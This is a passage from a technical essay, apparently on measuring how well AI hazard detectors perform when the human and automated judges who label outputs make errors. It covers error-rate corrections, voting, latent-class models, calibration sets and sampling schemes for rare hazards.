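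Forecasts of ice forming on aircraft are usually checked against pilots' reports. Briggs and colleagues tested how reliable those reports are by matching 74 of them with measurements from specially equipped research aircraft. The instruments found icing in 81.1% of the cases where pilots reported it (43 of 53) and in 81.0% of the cases where pilots reported none (17 of 21). The Clayton score of the reports is therefore about 0.002, and a perfect icing forecast checked against such reports would appear to have almost no skill.

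Yet the real forecast has a Peirce score of 0.31 against more than 15,000 pilot reports, calculated from counts in the same slides. That may be because the forecast and the pilots make some of the same mistakes. But the matched sample is also a weak basis for a ceiling, because it contains only 14 occasions without icing, and chance alone could have hidden a modest amount of skill in the reports. The research aircraft and the pilots also weren't necessarily in the same cloud at the same moment, so the matching may have been poor. Testers face the same difficulty when they check their judges against a small sample of AI outputs labeled by experts, because a ceiling estimated from a few dozen outputs can be as unreliable as the judges' labels.

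## Can the true score be recovered from noisy labels?

A tester who knows how often the judges err can calculate a detector's true Peirce score and F1, provided the judges' errors are independent of the detector's flags. When hazards are rare, the tester must know those error rates very precisely. Extra judges help if they make different mistakes, and some methods estimate each judge's error rates from the judges' disagreements alone. Both remedies can fail badly when the same outputs fool everyone. Without an assumption about shared errors, the labels in the running example are consistent with both a detector that catches 94% of hazards and one that catches none.

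### Correcting for known error rates

In the running example, the judges recognise 80% of hazards and mislabel 2% of safe outputs. They label 2,780 of 100,000 outputs hazardous, a share *m* of 2.78%. If *h* is the judges' hit rate and *f* their false-alarm rate, then *m* = *hp* + *f*(1 − *p*), and solving for the base rate gives

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen formula and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here it gives (2.78% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or 1%, which is correct. Knowing the base rate, the tester can calculate the Clayton score of the labels, which is 0.286. Dividing the apparent Peirce score of 0.254 by this gives the true score, 0.89.

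Dividing by a single factor can't correct F1, but the tester can apply the same formula separately to the flagged and the passed outputs. The judges labelled 740 of the 1,890 flagged outputs hazardous, or 39.2%. The formula corrects this to 47.6%, or 900 hazards. The judges also labelled 2,040 of the 98,110 passed outputs hazardous, which the formula corrects to 100. The tester can use these two corrected counts to reconstruct the original two-by-two table and calculate F1 or any other score from it.

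This step assumes independence, meaning that the judges recognise 80% of hazards and mislabel 2% of safe outputs in both groups. It also relies on a small difference between two large numbers. Of the 2,040 hazardous labels among the passed outputs, the tester expects 1,962 to be false (2% of 98,110), which leaves 78 recognised hazards. If the tester assumed a mislabelling rate of 2.05%, only 29 would be left, and the estimate of missed hazards would fall from 100 to 37. A rate of 2.1% would make the estimate negative.

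### How the correction breaks down

The problem gets worse as hazards become rarer. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same judges label 2.08% of outputs hazardous, and the example detector's apparent Peirce score is 0.034. If the tester wrongly believes that the judges mislabel 1% of safe outputs instead of 2%, the effect on the recovered score depends on where the tester gets the base rate.

| What the tester does | Base rate used | Share labelled hazardous used | Clayton score | Corrected Peirce |
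|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uses the correct error rates** | 0.1% | 2.08% | 0.038 | 0.89 |
| **Assumes 1% false labels and estimates the base rate from the labels** | 1.36% | 2.08% | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| **Assumes 1% false labels, knows the base rate, and calculates the share labelled hazardous** | 0.1% | 1.08% | 0.074 | 0.46 |
| **Assumes 1% false labels, knows the base rate, and uses the observed share** | 0.1% | 2.08% | 0.039 | 0.88 |

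The error distorts the corrected score mainly by distorting the estimated base rate. In the second row, the tester attributes half of the false labels to real hazards and concludes that hazards are almost 14 times as common as they are. In the last row, the tester makes the same mistake about the judges but has a good base rate from another source, and the corrected score is almost right. In the third row, the tester could have noticed that something was wrong, because the assumed error rates imply far fewer hazardous labels than the judges gave.

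A separate estimate of the base rate, perhaps from specialists who review a random sample, can be more useful than a better estimate of the judges' error rates. The base rate estimate also has to be accurate, because overestimating it by 50% lowers the corrected score by about a third.

Testers who measure judges' error rates with planted items need those items to resemble real outputs. If the planted hazards are blatant and the planted safe items are recipes and weather reports, the judges will look more accurate than they are on real outputs, and the correction for their errors will be too small.

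### Voting

The simplest remedy that doesn't require known error rates is to have several people label each output and take the majority label. Suppose three judges, each with the usual error rates, make independent mistakes. The majority recognises a hazard if all three judges do (0.8³, or 51.2%) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%), for a total of 89.6%. The same calculation for safe outputs gives a false-alarm rate of 0.12%.

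At a base rate of 1%, different voting rules give these results for the example detector:

| Rule for calling an output hazardous | Hazards labelled (of 1,000) | Safe outputs mislabelled (of 99,000) | Clayton score | Apparent Peirce | Apparent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One judge decides** | 800 | 1,980 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| **Any of three judges says yes** | 992 | 5,822 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
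| **At least two of three say yes** | 896 | 117 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| **All three say yes** | 512 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| ***True score*** | | | | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The majority rule brings both scores close to their true values. Requiring all three judges to agree brings the Peirce score even closer, because it removes nearly all false labels. But relying on that rule is risky, because the 512 hazards that all three judges recognise are probably the obvious ones. A detector probably catches more of those than of the rest, so the apparent Peirce score could exceed the true one. Labelling an output hazardous whenever at least one of the three judges flags it produces worse labels than using a single judge.

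Voting is much less effective if every judge gets some of the same outputs wrong. In the next table, each judge still misses 20% of hazards and mislabels 2% of safe outputs, but all the judges share some of these mistakes.

| Share of each judge's mistakes that all judges make | Clayton score, majority of three | Clayton score, very large panel |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| **A tenth** | 0.75 | 0.83 |
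| **Half** | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| **All** | 0.29 | 0.29 |

If all the judges share half of their mistakes, going from three judges to a thousand raises the Clayton score only from 0.46 to 0.48. A tester would do better to spend the money on a few judges with different training, who might catch what the others miss.

A vote can also be worse than one person's label, as it was for the students in Epping and colleagues' reanalysis, who misjudged blasts more often than not. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021), a study of how to score classifiers when people disagree, proves that a three-person panel can rank two classifiers in the wrong order when a single rater would have ranked them correctly.

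Taking a majority vote among judges can make the worse detector score higher. Suppose detectors X and Y disagree on only 500 outputs, and X is right on all of them. Of these, 100 are clear outputs, which 95% of judges label correctly, and 400 are deceptive ones, which only 40% of judges label correctly. A single judge will agree with X on about 255 of the 500 outputs and with Y on 245, so X correctly scores slightly higher. A majority of three judges is right on 99% of the clear outputs but on only 35% of the deceptive ones. It agrees with X on about 240 outputs and with Y on 260, so Y scores higher.

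### Estimating error rates from disagreements

If the judges' error rates are unknown, we can infer them from the pattern of the judges' agreement. Each judge in the example labels 2.78% of outputs hazardous. Two judges labelling at random at that rate would both label about 77 outputs in 100,000 hazardous, but these two do so for 680. If their errors are independent, the roughly 600 extra agreements occur only because some outputs are hazardous and both judges tend to recognise them.

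In general, if judges 1 and 2 have Peirce scores *J*₁ and *J*₂, the share of outputs that both label hazardous exceeds the chance level by

*e*₁₂ = *p*(1 − *p*) *J*₁ *J*₂

With two judges, this is one equation with three unknowns. A third judge adds *e*₁₃ and *e*₂₃, and combining the three gives

*e*₁₂ *e*₁₃ / *e*₂₃ = *p*(1 − *p*) *J*₁²

The share of outputs that all three judges label hazardous then gives the missing equation for *p*. Once *p* is known, each judge's Peirce score, hit rate and false-alarm rate can be calculated.

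Statisticians call this a latent-class model because the class of each output, hazardous or safe, is hidden. A model is identifiable if perfect knowledge of the label frequencies would determine its unknowns. Three judges can produce eight patterns of labels. The shares of these patterns must add up to 1, so they provide seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: the base rate, three hit rates and three false-alarm rates. Two judges provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns, so infinitely many answers fit their labels equally well.

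The Hui-Walter method needs only two judges, who both label two streams of outputs with different base rates, such as ordinary chats and answers to hostile prompts. The judges' paired labels give three independent frequencies per stream, or six in total. The method's main assumption is that each judge's error rates are the same in both streams. This leaves six unknowns, matching the number of frequencies: two base rates, two hit rates and two false-alarm rates. But the experiments on rare targets suggest that judges become more reluctant to say "hazardous" when hazards are rare, so the assumption is doubtful for hazard labels.

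Even an identifiable model has a second solution that fits the labels equally well, with hazardous and safe outputs swapped. Testers rule it out by assuming the judges do better than chance.

With real data, the equations rarely fit exactly, and not every judge labels every output. The Dawid-Skene method deals with both problems by working in rounds:

1. Treat the majority label of each output as provisionally correct.
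2. Estimate the base rate, and each judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate, from those provisional labels.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each output is a hazard, giving more weight to judges who seem more accurate.
4. Estimate the rates again, with each output counting partly as a hazard and partly as safe according to its probability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

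In the example with three judges, an output has a 99.8% chance of being a hazard if all three label it hazardous, 77% if two do, and 1.7% if only one does. About 5,800 outputs have a single hazardous label, and 96 of the 1,000 hazards are among them. A majority vote would miss all 96. To score a detector, the tester enters its flags as a fourth set of labels, and the model estimates the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate along with the judges'.

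All of this assumes that only the hidden class makes the labels agree. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 hazards and 990 safe outputs look alarming, perhaps because they name a toxic chemical. Each judge labels 85% of the alarming outputs and 1% of the others hazardous, whether or not they are. The example detector flags exactly the 1,890 alarming outputs. A latent-class model will split the outputs into the alarming ones and the rest, because those two groups explain the labels perfectly, and will treat the alarming group as the hazards. It will then estimate a base rate of 1.89% and give the detector a Peirce score of 1.0 and an F1 of 1.0, although the true values are 0.89 and 0.62.

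Adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't expose the mistake, and neither would testing the model's fit, because the fit is already perfect. The model correctly captures what the judges respond to, which in this case is how an output looks.

Some versions of the model allow for errors that particular judges share, as the best model of the campylobacter tests did. But each link between judges adds an unknown, and three judges supply only as many numbers as the model already has unknowns. Four judges supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, so a few links can be added. Someone still has to guess which judges are linked, and no such model can recover a hazard that everyone involved mistakes for a safe output.

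### Calibration sets and "Noisy but Valid"

Another remedy is to measure a cheaper judge's errors against a small calibration set labeled by trusted people. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng and colleagues use this method to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. People and an automated judge label the same small random sample of outputs, and comparing their labels gives the judge's hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*. The judge then labels a much larger sample of *N* outputs on its own.

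If the limit on failures is *r*, a model exactly at the limit should have a share *r′* = *F* + (*H* − *F*)*r* of its outputs flagged. A simple test would certify any model that is clearly below *r′*. But *H* and *F* are themselves estimates, so Feng and colleagues lower the cut-off to allow for chance errors in all three measurements. For a 5% risk of certifying a model that is over the limit, the cut-off is

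*r′* − 1.645 √[*r′*(1 − *r′*)/*N* + *r*²*H*(1 − *H*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *r*)²*F*(1 − *F*)/*n*₀]

*n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of failures and non-failures in the calibration set. Suppose the example detector serves as the automated judge, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The limit is 1%, the calibration set has 1,000 outputs including 10 hazards, and the judge labels another 100,000. Then *r′* is 1.89% and the cut-off is 1.35%. Nearly all of the gap between them comes from uncertainty about the judge's false-alarm rate, so having the judge label more than 100,000 outputs would hardly help.

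Feng and colleagues tried the test on simulated data, on small classifiers of toxic comments, and on the language model Alpaca-7B, using a public dataset of safe and unsafe answers. The risk of wrongly certifying a model stayed near the intended 5%. The test certified acceptable models considerably more often than a test based only on the human labels when the automated judge was good, but it could do worse when the judge was poor.

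A rival method, prediction-powered inference, usually did even better. It takes the share of the large sample that the automated judge flags and corrects it by the average difference between human and automated labels in the small sample. Feng and colleagues prefer their own method because it shows what kind of errors the judge makes, which helps testers choose a judge. No practical method matched an ideal test that is given the judge's true error rates.

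Their simulated example used a limit of 25%, which is far from the conditions of a rare hazard. They derive a condition for when the automated judge is worth using in large samples. If *x* is the model's true failure rate, the judge helps only if

(*H* − *F*)² > [*r*²*H*(1 − *H*)/*x* + (1 − *r*)²*F*(1 − *F*)/(1 − *x*)] / [*x*(1 − *x*)]

For the judge above, the left side is 0.79. With a limit of 25% and a true failure rate of 20%, the right side is 0.22, so the judge helps. With a limit of 1% and a true rate of 0.1%, the right side is 18.7, so the tester would learn more by using only the failures that people found in the calibration set.

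The guarantee is also weaker when failures are rare. The 5% risk is exact only in the limit of large samples. The amount by which the actual risk can exceed 5% shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of failures in the calibration set, and there may be ten or fewer. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare, and suggest exact methods for small counts.

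The method also treats the human labels as correct. Feng and colleagues state that any bias in those labels carries over into the certificate, and they leave treating the truth as hidden to future work. Such bias matters a lot for rare hazards. If the calibration labelers mislabel 2% of safe outputs, a model with a true hazard rate of 0.1% will appear to fail 2.08% of the time, and it can't reliably pass a 1% limit however many outputs they label. If they label every safe output correctly but miss 20% of hazards, a model with a true rate of 1.2% will appear to have a rate of 0.96%, within the limit.

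### What the labels show without independence

A tester who won't assume independence can still work out which true scores are possible, but even knowing the labels' exact error rate may not narrow them to one. In a simple example from Resnick and colleagues, half of the items are positive, the reference labels are right on 90% of each class, and a classifier agrees with the labels on 90% of items. The classifier may be right on every item, with label errors causing all the disagreements. But it may also be right on only 80% of items, if it repeats every label error and makes an equal number of its own.

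The range is much wider for rare hazards. Suppose the tester knows that the judges in the running example missed exactly 200 hazards and mislabelled exactly 1,980 safe outputs, but doesn't know which ones. The detector flagged 1,890 outputs, and the judges labelled 740 of them as hazardous.

In the best case for the detector, all 740 are real hazards and it also flagged the 200 hazards that the judges missed, so it caught 940 of 1,000. In the worst case, all 740 are safe outputs that the judges mislabelled and the detector missed the same 200 hazards as the judges, so it caught none.

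| | Worst case | Independent errors | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards caught (of 1,000)** | 0 | 900 | 940 |
| **Peirce score** | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| **F1** | 0 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| **Accuracy** | 97.1% | 98.9% | 99.0% |

All three columns are consistent with the same flags, labels and judge error rates. Only accuracy has a narrow range, and it is the least useful of the three scores for a rare hazard.

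The worst case is implausible, since the detector would have to flag hundreds of safe outputs that the judges mistake for hazards and not one real hazard. A weaker assumption than independence can exclude it. If the judges mislabel at most one in ten of the detector's false alarms, rather than the one in 50 that independence implies, the detector must have caught between 61% and 94% of the hazards. A specialist review would narrow the range further. If specialists checked the 740 outputs that both the detector and the judges flagged, and found that 720 were hazards, the hit rate would have to be between 72% and 92%. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 hazards that the judges missed.

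Resnick and colleagues consider it generally unsafe to assume that a classifier's errors are unrelated to human errors. They recommend that, where items have a true answer, testers establish it for at least a sample of them.

### When more than one label is reasonable

For some outputs, the definition of a hazard doesn't determine the correct label. A policy may forbid "detailed" instructions for picking locks without a limit on how much detail is allowed, so a careful judge could defend either label. No correction formula applies to these outputs because they have no true label to recover.

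Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) extended the toxicity study described earlier to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They recommend asking people to select every label they consider reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one. The tester then learns how many people consider "hazardous" a reasonable label, rather than whether the output is a hazard.

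A forced choice between yes and no can hide how many people find both answers reasonable. Suppose 40% of people call an output hazardous when they have to choose. It could be that 40% are sure it is hazardous and 60% are sure it isn't. It could also be that 20% are sure it isn't and 80% find both answers reasonable, with half of those choosing yes. If an operator wants to block anything that at least half of people would accept as hazardous, the output should pass in the first case and be blocked in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that a tester can't tell such cases apart from forced choices alone. Adding a "maybe" option fixes the problem if people know to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

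Across the 11 tasks, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* found that the automated judge chosen by the usual method, which relies on forced choices, performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen by the new method. The 34% figure given earlier comes from the smaller first version of the study. In an intermediate version with eight models, Mistral Small ranked first as a judge of toxicity under the new method but seventh under the usual one.

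The toxicity result depends on what share of the people who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted it. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume this share because the comments came with forced-choice labels. In the first version, with five models, the usual method chose Claude Sonnet 3.5. If 20% or fewer of those people would have accepted "toxic", Sonnet was the best choice. If 30% would have, its decisions matched people's 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. So the study shows that a large loss is possible, but the size of the loss on toxicity depends partly on the assumed share.

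In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that ordinary rater mistakes affected the ranking of judges less than differences in how people and models settle unclear cases. This agrees with the earlier result that independent errors preserve the Peirce ranking. However, the mistakes strongly distorted estimates of how common toxic items were.

### How many people is a detector worth?

Resnick and colleagues propose a different measure for disputed labels, called rater equivalence. It is the smallest number of people whose combined labels would predict another person's label as well as the detector does. It therefore assesses whether the detector can replace a panel of people, not whether its flags are correct.

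To calculate it, the tester needs several people's labels for each item. The tester sets aside one person's label as the target, scores the detector against it, then does the same for panels of one other person, two other people, and so on. The tester repeats this with different people as the target. Each panel's prediction is based on how people labeled other items. For example, if a fourth person said yes on 90% of the other items that had two yeses and a no, a panel with those three labels predicts yes with a probability of 90%.

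The target is a single person's label because a majority vote exaggerates how much people agree. Suppose 60% of people would call each item in a set hazardous. A detector that flags everything would agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. It would agree with the majority of a very large panel almost 100% of the time, even though 40% of people would still disagree with each flag. Resnick and colleagues therefore advise testers to score a detector against each person separately and average the results.

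They applied the measure to three older systems:

| System | What it predicts | Rater equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| **Jigsaw's classifier of Wikipedia comments** | Whether a person will see a personal attack | 7.63 |
| **Reddit's net votes** | Which of two images a person will prefer | 2.39 |
| **CredBank's classifier of news events** | Whether a person will call an event "certainly accurate" | 0.48 |

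A value of 7.63 means a panel with eight people for 63% of items and seven for the rest. The Jigsaw figure is uncertain because a panel of that size gains little from one more member. It was 4.24 before Resnick and colleagues adjusted the classifier's probabilities to match how often people saw an attack. CredBank's classifier had a reported precision and recall of 50% to 75%, yet it was less useful than one person's labels on half of the items.

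The measure helps readers interpret low scores. In the running example, the detector's apparent Peirce score against one judge is only 0.25, but a second judge scores 0.22 against the first, and a majority vote of three other judges scores 0.26. If the errors of the detector and the judges are all independent, the detector is almost as good as a majority vote of three judges.

Rater equivalence suits questions such as whether a joke is offensive, where people's opinions are the standard. Resnick and colleagues also recommend scoring against individuals when there is a correct answer but a mistake on an obvious case is worse than one on a borderline case. If there is a correct answer and every mistake is equally bad, they find no theoretical basis for choosing any particular number of judges. They think such cases are uncommon when the truth is unavailable, but hazard detection may often be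 one. A workable recipe for a nerve agent is just as dangerous when bland wording gets it past most readers, and testing whether it works may be illegal or too dangerous.

A high rater equivalence can be misleading for hazards like that. In the example where the judges and the detector respond only to how alarming an output looks, no panel of those judges, however large, could outperform the detector. Its rater equivalence would therefore be infinite, even though it missed 100 hazards and more than half of its flags were false alarms.

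## How many outputs must people label?

To measure a hit rate of about 90% with a standard error of three percentage points, testers need about 100 labeled hazards. If one output in 1,000 is a hazard, people must label about 100,000 randomly sampled outputs to find that many. Testers can reduce this number by choosing carefully which outputs to label, but each way of choosing relies on an assumption about the hazards that the detector misses. We again assume that the labels are correct, until we return to the judges' errors below.

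### The number of hazards sets the precision

Suppose a test contains *n*₁ hazards and *n*₀ safe outputs. The hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F* come from separate groups of outputs, so their sampling variances add up:

variance of the Peirce score = *H*(1 − *H*)/*n*₁ + *F*(1 − *F*)/*n*₀

The example detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, 100,000 random outputs contain about 100 hazards and 99,900 safe outputs. The hazard term is 0.0009, and the safe-output term is about 9,000 times smaller. The standard error is the square root of their sum, which is 0.03, or 3 percentage points, and almost all of it comes from the 100 hazards. With only 1,000 safe outputs, the false-alarm rate would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. People label the other 98,900 only because they have to search all the outputs to find the hazards.

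A sample of 10,000 outputs contains about ten hazards on average, but it could easily contain as few as four or as many as 17. If it contains ten and the detector catches nine, a 95% Wilson interval for the detector's hit rate runs from 60% to 98%, so the detector may miss as few as one hazard in 50 or as many as two in five. The Wilson interval works better for small counts than adding and subtracting two standard errors.

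Samples this small appear in published work. In *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025), some groups of patients had only 3 to 21 positive examinations for a rare finding, and sampling noise dominates those estimates, according to the paper. Rare events also limit sample sizes in simulations. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) used 100 events per simulated test at most base rates but only 20 at a base rate of one in a million, where 20 events require about 20 million cases.

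Comparing two detectors can take even more hazards. Suppose one detector catches 90 of 100 hazards and another catches 85 of the same 100, with ten caught only by the first and five only by the second. Chance alone would produce a ten-to-five split, or a more uneven one, about 30% of the time. If the proportions stayed the same, the difference would become statistically significant at about 230 hazards, or 230,000 random outputs.

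### Intervals for F1

F1 mixes hazards with false alarms, so it needs a different calculation. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, set aside the correct passes, which F1 ignores, and look only at the other *ν* = *a* + *b* + *c* outputs. The share of these that are catches, *T* = *a*/*ν*, is the threat score mentioned earlier. It is a simple proportion, so a tester can work out an ordinary interval for it and convert both ends:

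F1 = 2*T* / (1 + *T*)

In the sample of 10,000, the example detector would typically have nine catches, one miss and 100 false alarms. *T* is 9/110, or 0.08, with a Wilson interval from 0.044 to 0.148. F1 is therefore 0.15, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.26.

Lam and colleagues also give the standard error of F1, which for large samples is

√[F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1)² / (2*ν*)]

The common Wald interval adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, and it is unreliable when F1 is close to 0 or 1. If a detector caught all ten hazards and raised no false alarms, its F1 would be 1 and its Wald interval would have zero width, even though ten hazards are too few to show that it is perfect. The Wilson interval would run from 0.84 to 1. In simulations, Lam and colleagues found that two Wilson-type methods had better coverage and length than the Wald interval and the older Clopper-Pearson interval.

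These formulas assume a simple random sample. Testers who label a larger share of some groups of outputs than of others have to weight the counts before they calculate F1.

### Labelling the flags and a sample of the rest

Reviewers often read flagged outputs anyway, so the usual way to reduce labeling is to label every flagged output and only a sample of those the detector passed. Suppose the detector checks 1,000,000 outputs, including 1,000 hazards. It flags 10,890, of which 900 are hazards, and passes 989,110, of which 100 are hazards.

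If the tester computes the hit rate from the labelled outputs alone, the result will be far too high, because the detector caught almost every labelled hazard. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors mostly order a biopsy after a suspicious scan, so they seldom learn about the cancers that the scan missed. The mistake was once common even in leading journals. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies.

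Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy and five have cancer. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the biopsies found cancer in two thirds of the abnormal group and one in eight of the normal group. At those rates, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans probably have cancer, as do 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan's hit rate is therefore 67/117, or 57%.

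This is the Begg-Greenes correction. For a hazard detector it reads

hit rate = *N*₁*r*₁ / (*N*₁*r*₁ + *N*₀*r*₀)

where *N*₁ and *N*₀ are the numbers of flagged and passed outputs, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the shares of hazards among the labelled ones in each group. It assumes that, within each group, the choice of what to label has nothing to do with whether an output is a hazard. A tester who adds passed outputs that users complained about breaks the assumption.

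The correction is right on average but can be far off in a single test. Suppose the tester labels all 10,890 flagged outputs and a random sample of 1,000 passed outputs. The chance that the sample contains none of the 100 missed hazards is (1 − 100/989,110)^1,000, or about 90%. If it contains one, the correction counts it as about 989 missed hazards.

| Hazards found in the sample | Chance | Estimated misses | Hit rate | Peirce | F1 |
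|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 90% | 0 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.153 |
| **1** | 9% | 989 | 48% | 0.47 | 0.141 |
| **2** | 0.5% | 1,978 | 31% | 0.30 | 0.131 |
| ***True values*** | | 100 | 90% | 0.89 | 0.151 |

No possible result of this sample gives a hit rate near 90%. Finding no hazards is also weak evidence that the detector is good, because that result is compatible at the 95% level with about 3,000 misses and a hit rate of 23%.

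F1 hardly changes, because at this base rate most of the detector's errors are false alarms, and the tester has counted all of those. Labelling the flagged outputs is therefore an efficient way to measure precision and F1 for very rare hazards, but it gives almost no information about the Peirce score.

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. One study of a cervical cancer test found no missed cases and reported a corrected hit rate of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the definitive test. The corrected area under the ROC curve was about as uncertain as in a study of 100 patients who all had that test.

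The tester would have to label about 89,000 passed outputs to reduce the standard error of the hit rate to three percentage points. Adding the flagged outputs brings the total to 100,000, no fewer than a simple random sample would need.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) ran a search on this scale, using a keyword filter to look for mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes. To find out what the filter missed, the study screened 499,306 random reports without a keyword match and found 45 positives, or 9 per 100,000. That is close to the rate of missed hazards in the example. Human coders read only 407 reports in the whole study, and a model did most of the screening, so the count could leave out mentions that both the filter and the model missed.

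Checking a sample of rejected items takes far fewer labels when misses are common among them. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a literature review, a second reader checked 122 of the 591 papers that screeners had excluded and restored seven. The sample covered all 41 reasons for exclusion, so the review weighted each reason by its number of papers and estimated that 4.5% of the exclusions were mistakes. Because the review had kept more than 1,500 papers, a rough estimate of the misses was enough to put its hit rate between 97.5% and 99.8%. By contrast, only 0.01% of the passed outputs in the example are misses.

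### Judges who mislabel 2% of safe outputs

Suppose the labels come from the judges used earlier, who recognise 80% of hazards and mislabel 2% of safe outputs. In the sample of 1,000 passed outputs, they label about 20 as hazardous, and very probably all 20 are safe. Each stands for 989 outputs, so the tester concludes that the detector missed about 19,780 hazards. Among the flagged outputs, the judges label 920 as hazardous, of which 720 are hazards and 200 are false alarms. The apparent hit rate is 920 / (920 + 19,780), or about 4%.

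More labels of the same kind don't help. In a sample of 10,000, the judges would label about 200 outputs hazardous, and the measured hit rate would still be about 4%. Correcting for the known error rate doesn't make the small sample reliable either, because the number of false labels typically varies by four or five from one sample to the next, and each counts as about 1,000 misses.

Having specialists carefully reread the 20 outputs is far more useful. If they judge all 20 safe, the estimate falls from 19,800 misses to zero. A sample of 1,000 is still too small, but the same procedure works on a larger one. Suppose the judges label 100,000 passed outputs, which contain about ten hazards. They recognise eight of these and wrongly label 2,000 safe outputs hazardous. Specialists then reread everything the judges labelled hazardous, including the 920 flags.

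| Share of the judges' false labels that specialists confirm | "Misses" left in the sample | Scaled up to all passed outputs | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100% (no review)** | 2,008 | 19,861 | 4% |
| **5%** | 108 | 1,068 | 41% |
| **1%** | 28 | 277 | 72% |
| **0%** | 8 | 79 | 90% |

The specialists read fewer than 3,000 outputs, but they must make almost no mistakes, because confirming just one false label in 100 loses 18 points. So it is worth having two specialists read each output and a third settle their disagreements.

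Rereading only the outputs labelled hazardous won't find hazards that the judges overlooked. In the last row this doesn't distort the estimated hit rate, because the judges overlook 20% of the hazards in both groups. But the hazards that a detector misses are probably harder for people to spot too. If the judges recognised only four of the ten in the sample, the estimated hit rate would be 95%.

### Cheaper ways to find missed hazards

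Testers can find missed hazards in several ways without reading 100,000 outputs. The table compares these methods on the same million outputs, assuming the labels are correct. The figures in the last three rows also depend on assumptions given below.

| Method | Outputs to label | Standard error of the hit rate | Hazards it may overlook or misrepresent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random sample** | 100,000 | 3 points | None in particular |
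| **All flags and a random sample of the rest** | 100,000 | 3 points | None in particular |
| **All flags, and the rest sampled by score** | 41,000 | 3 points | Hazards that the detector scores very low |
| **All flags from two detectors** | 21,000 | 1 point | Hazards that both detectors miss |
| **Constructed hazards** | 1,000 | 1 point | Hazards unlike the constructed ones |

### Sampling by detector score

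Many missed hazards probably score just below the detector's threshold. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring outputs that the detector passed contain 80 of the 100 missed hazards. The tester labels all 10,000, plus a random 20,000 of the other 979,110 passed outputs. The random sample contains no hazards about two times in three, and the estimated hit rate is then 92%. If the sample contains one hazard, the estimate is 87%. This is much better than an estimate that jumps between 100% and 48%.

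Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend stratified sampling for social media platforms. The Act, an EU law, requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, which they interpret as precision and recall. They argue that estimating recall from a plain random sample could be so expensive that it would interfere disproportionately with a platform's right to do business. Estimates from a stratified sample stay unbiased even if the classifier's scores are poor, because the tester weights each group's results by the group's size.

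Poor scores make the estimate less precise. If only 20 of the missed hazards were among the 10,000 highest-scoring outputs, the same 30,000 labels would give a standard error of almost six points. Testers can also group outputs by something other than the detector's score. Tan and Heagerty (2019), in *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes*, group medical records by other variables related to the outcome to decide which records experts should read. For AI outputs, testers might use a user's earlier policy violations.

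More elaborate methods give each output its own probability of being selected for labeling. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017) points out that the best probabilities depend on the F1 the tester is trying to measure and on how likely each output is to be a hazard. The tester therefore has to update them as labels come in. Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues tested such a method in *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), using image classifiers for categories that made up at most 0.1% of the data. They could estimate F1 with a standard error of 0.07 (a variance of 0.005) from as few as 100 labels.

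To achieve this, Poms and colleagues sampled only from the highest-scoring images, starting with a range a few times the number flagged and widening it each round. They acknowledge that this introduces bias by undersampling missed cases, but found that the gain in precision far outweighed it. That tradeoff makes sense for estimating F1 on photographs. With a hazard detector, the same method would give most of the million outputs no chance of selection, and a dangerous answer that the detector scores as very safe may be the failure the operator most needs to know about.

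Giving every output at least a small chance of being labelled removes the bias, but the estimate can still be noisy. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) starts with a cheap automated rating for each output. If a person also labels the output, the method adds the difference between the label and the rating, divided by the output's chance of being labelled. The result is unbiased however bad the automated ratings are. But if an output with a 0.1% chance of being labelled is labelled and turns out to be a hazard that the automated rating missed, it adds about 1,000 hazards to the estimate.

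### A second detector

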